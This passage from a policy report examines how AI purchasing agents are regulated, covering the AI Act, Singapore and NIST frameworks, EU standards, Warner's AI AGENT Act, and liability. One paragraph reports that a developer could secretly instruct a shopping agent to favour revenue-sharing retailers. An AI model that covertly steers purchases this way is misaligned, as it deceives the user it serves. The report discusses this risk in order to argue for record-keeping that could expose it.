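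The group also asked whether the other party should take precautions, such as blocking agents from a website that isn't designed for them. As agents become common, a shop that accepts an order for 100 mugs without asking for confirmation may look less careful than it does today.

### Is a purchasing agent high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act's rules on accuracy, human oversight and logging apply to high-risk systems, and an agent that buys toner almost certainly isn't one. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, employee evaluation, access to education and decisions about people's credit, but not the purchase of ordinary goods.

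Solicitors Journal points out that the Act covers agents even though it doesn't mention them, and that some may well be high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk depends more on what it does than on what it is called. If the furniture chain's sales agent assesses whether a shopper is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it probably falls under Annex III. An agent that screens freelance designers for a firm and picks one to hire might too. A provider can avoid the high-risk label for some Annex III systems that do only a narrow task or pose no significant risk, but not if the system profiles individuals.

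The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for systems in Annex III and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Providers outside the EU must also comply if they place their systems on the EU market.

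A European firm that uses an ordinary purchasing agent still has some duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate and use their systems. For the purchasing firm, this could mean training the people who review orders. Providers must also generally design a system that deals directly with people, such as an agent that negotiates with a salesperson, so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. National authorities received their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, though some countries still had to set up those authorities.

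The high-risk rules may affect ordinary agents indirectly as well. A large customer can require its provider to meet them by contract, or an expert witness can describe them to a court as good practice. The standards behind the rules are therefore relevant to the purchasing firm even though the rules don't directly apply to it.

### What the main documents ask for

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, was among the first government guides written for agents. Under this voluntary framework, companies should limit an agent's powers before deploying it, give it an identity tied to someone responsible, test it, and "make humans meaningfully accountable". This last measure includes requiring approval at significant points, such as a payment or another action that is hard to reverse. The advice is sensible for the purchasing firm, but the firm must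 still work out which of its 333 daily orders are significant. IMDA's working group favoured a similar graduated approach, in which humans authorise the more significant decisions and routine ones receive exception-based monitoring.

In the United States, the main body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards and guidance. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before agents were common. In it, NIST asks organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems, define how people will oversee them, and measure performance in conditions similar to actual use. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so a firm that accepts 50 bad orders a month and one that accepts 500 could both follow it.

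In February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which is meant to support industry-developed standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper that month on identifying and authorising agents. It proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents, including how to trace an agent's actions back to the person who authorised them. The paper invites comments and sets no requirements, so a supplier can't ask whether a customer's agent complies with it.

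The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that share a committee on AI, for standards on record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among other areas. European Parliament Research describes a long series of delays. The Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025, and the two organisations missed both dates. The amending law cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

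By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had finished one harmonised standard, EN 18286. It sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to plan, check and correct its work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect from October 14, 2026, when the reference appeared in the Official Journal.

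The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 covers only the requirements the standard deals with. A provider could follow every procedure in it and still sell an agent that gets 2% of orders wrong, as long as it had set its targets and handled the failures properly. For the purchasing firm, compliance is some evidence that the provider is well run, but little evidence that the agent will get the next order right.

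The standards that would cover agents' behaviour in more detail are unfinished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists logging, transparency and human oversight as three parts of one framework still under development. The logging part, prEN 18229-1, went to CEN's members for comment in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

ISO and IEC, which write international standards, are working on logging too. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, had reached its final draft. The two bodies published a general standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and outside auditors can certify companies against it. A company that adopts its controls has to decide when its AI systems will keep event logs, which must include whenever they are in use. It also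 has to define how it will test the systems, and again it sets its own criteria for passing.

The table compares these documents with the AI Act. A dagger (†) marks a measure that a document names without setting a figure or other test that a firm could clearly fail. A dash means the measure is not a main subject of the document.

| Document | Status | Oversight | Logging | Registration or identity | Performance |
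|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary; January 2026 | Approval at significant points † | Monitor and log † | Identity tied to someone responsible | Test before deployment † |
| NIST's risk framework | Voluntary; January 2023 | Define and document it † | Monitor systems in use † | Internal inventory | Measure in realistic conditions † |
| NIST's paper on agent identity | Proposal; February 2026 | – | Trace actions to a person † | Identify and authorise agents | – |
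| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Law; duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | "Effective" oversight † | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | EU database for certain systems | "Appropriate" accuracy † |
| EN 18286 | Harmonised standard; October 2026 | – | – | – | Provider's quality procedures † |
| prEN 18229 | In development | Part 3, unfinished | Part 1, in draft | – | – |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published; December 2023 | Assign responsibilities † | Event logs during use † | – | Company sets its own criteria † |
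| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June 2026 | – | Main subject, not final in June | – | – |

Every measure except registration, where an agent is either listed or not, needs a threshold. The only figure in the table is the AI Act's six months for keeping logs. The purchasing firm couldn't learn from the table what error rate is too high, what share of bad orders its reviewers should catch, or how quickly someone must be able to stop the agent.

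There is a good reason these documents don't set numerical limits on error rates. They cover software that reads medical scans as well as software that buys toner, and an error rate that is harmless when buying toner could kill people when reading scans. Still, a standard could specify how providers measure and report errors and let each buyer choose its own limit.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's bill on consumers' agents would make some of these recommendations duties under US federal law. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives its full name as the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026. The bill would require agents to work under "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable user authorization" and to keep records of what they do. NIST would have to identify technical standards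 for authentication and other dealings between agents and online platforms.

The checks for merchants in Google's payment protocol don't cover cases where a shopper withdraws permission early. Revocable authorisation would fill this gap. If a shopper cancels an agent's authority at 10:00 and the agent buys a $400 chair at 10:02, somebody has to bear the loss. A useful rule would set how fast a cancellation must reach shops and who pays for purchases made before it arrives. NIST might set the time limit through a technical standard, but who pays is a legal question.

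The duty to keep records could help with another problem that The Regulatory Review describes. A developer can secretly instruct a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. The purchase would fall within the user's permission, so limits on the agent's scope wouldn't prevent it. Records could reveal the bias if they included the developer's instructions and the offers the agent rejected.

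Warner introduced the bill in 2026. It has no legal force yet and will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. It covers consumer-facing agents, so it probably wouldn't apply to a firm's internal purchasing agent.

### Standards written by the companies they bind

Companies that build AI have a strong interest in standards they can easily meet, and they can afford to send experts to committee meetings for years. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, received a complaint about how AI standards are made. According to the Ombudsman, the complainant had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, as the title of her office's *Commission asked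 to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates. She can't force the Commission to act.

Another difficulty is that standards bodies usually sell their documents, so a shopper or small firm may have to pay to read the rules a provider is supposed to follow. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the release of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The same reasoning should apply to harmonised standards for AI.

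The usual argument for including companies in standards committees is that they know the technology best, and a committee without them would write requirements that nobody could meet. This is true but incomplete. EU law also requires standards bodies to encourage participation by consumer groups, trade unions and small firms, and the EU helps pay for some of it, but a consumer group with one AI specialist can't follow every draft.

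Industry involvement doesn't always decide the outcome. The 27 people IMDA thanks for its discussion paper include employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but nobody listed as representing a consumer association. Yet the paper discusses consumers' weak bargaining position at length and warns developers not to rely on sweeping disclaimers. It makes no policy recommendations, though, so the contributors had less to lose than they would on a committee writing binding rules.

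### Competing specifications

Several groups are defining how an agent proves who it is and what it may do. Google's protocol for signed mandates, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, Visa's protocol for trusted agents and Web Bot Auth partly overlap, and NIST may add guidance. If each format costs a supplier $10,000 to support and the supplier earns $80 per order, it needs 125 additional orders per format to recover the cost. Many small suppliers would support only the format their largest customer uses.

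Suppliers can't read the limits on an agent's authority if their software doesn't support the format. A purchasing firm might sign a mandate capping its agent's orders at $5,000 and send it to a supplier whose software discards it. Whether the supplier should have known about the cap would then depend partly on how common the format was, which nobody can say while several formats are competing.

Competition also has benefits, because nobody yet knows which design will resist fraud best, and an early monopoly could leave every shop dependent on one company's choices. Some apparent rivals are also complementary. Smith sees a division of labour between the international and European logging standards, with international bodies supplying much of the technical foundation for the European work. The mandate formats may become complementary too, since the FIDO Alliance is drawing on both Google's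 and Mastercard's work. It would help most if these groups first agreed on a short list of common fields, such as the spending limit and expiry date, and left the rest to competition.

### Standards fixed before the evidence is in

A standard can require a safeguard before anyone knows how well it works. If a committee had decided in 2025 that a person must approve every action an agent takes, it would have had little experimental evidence for that decision. Some 2026 experiments suggested that an automated checker catches far more of the dangerous actions than tired reviewers do. Firms would have had to keep paying for the weaker safeguard until the committee revised the standard.

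Europe's effort to speed up its delayed standards increases this risk. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a procedure that skips the final vote if members respond favourably to a draft during the comment stage, and leaves their comments for the next version. The logging standard could therefore be published with a serious gap even if an expert spots it. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and say the comment stage remains open to all national members and stakeholders.

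Waiting also causes problems, because agents are already placing orders and each firm without a standard has to invent its own log format and tests. Much of a logging standard is also unlikely to go out of date, since a record of the instruction, the offer and the order will be useful whichever model the agent runs on. The case for delay is stronger for oversight, where the evidence is still changing quickly. Committees could reduce the risk of an oversight standard going out of date by specifying the result and not the method. A firm could then use people, software or both, as long as it measured how many bad orders got through.

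### When compliance becomes an excuse

A company that has followed a standard will say so when something goes wrong, and its certificate may then be accepted without a proper inquiry into whether the agent was safe to use. A provider with a certified management system could sell an agent that it knew would buy the wrong cartridges, then cite the certificate when customers complained.

Courts have long been wary of this argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Hardly any tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. English courts will also reject a common professional practice if it has no logical basis. The AI Act's presumption concerns compliance with the Act,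 so it doesn't by itself defeat a customer's negligence claim.

Some liability doesn't depend on how much care someone took. A&O Shearman gives the taskforce's example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. Even if the trust took every reasonable step, it could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

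Singapore's working group disagreed about whether the law should go further in this direction. Some members feared that strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, would treat a company that invested in testing and guardrails the same as one that hadn't, and so discourage such investment. Others answered that responsible deployment shouldn't by itself excuse a company, because it chose to deploy an agent knowing agents are unpredictable.

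The first group's worry seems overstated for ordinary purchasing errors, because the firm already pays for most of them. It is more serious for rare disasters that would bankrupt the firm before it paid most of the loss. A regulator has to check the safeguards against such disasters beforehand, and a standard that gave the regulator a number to check would be much more useful than the standards in the table.
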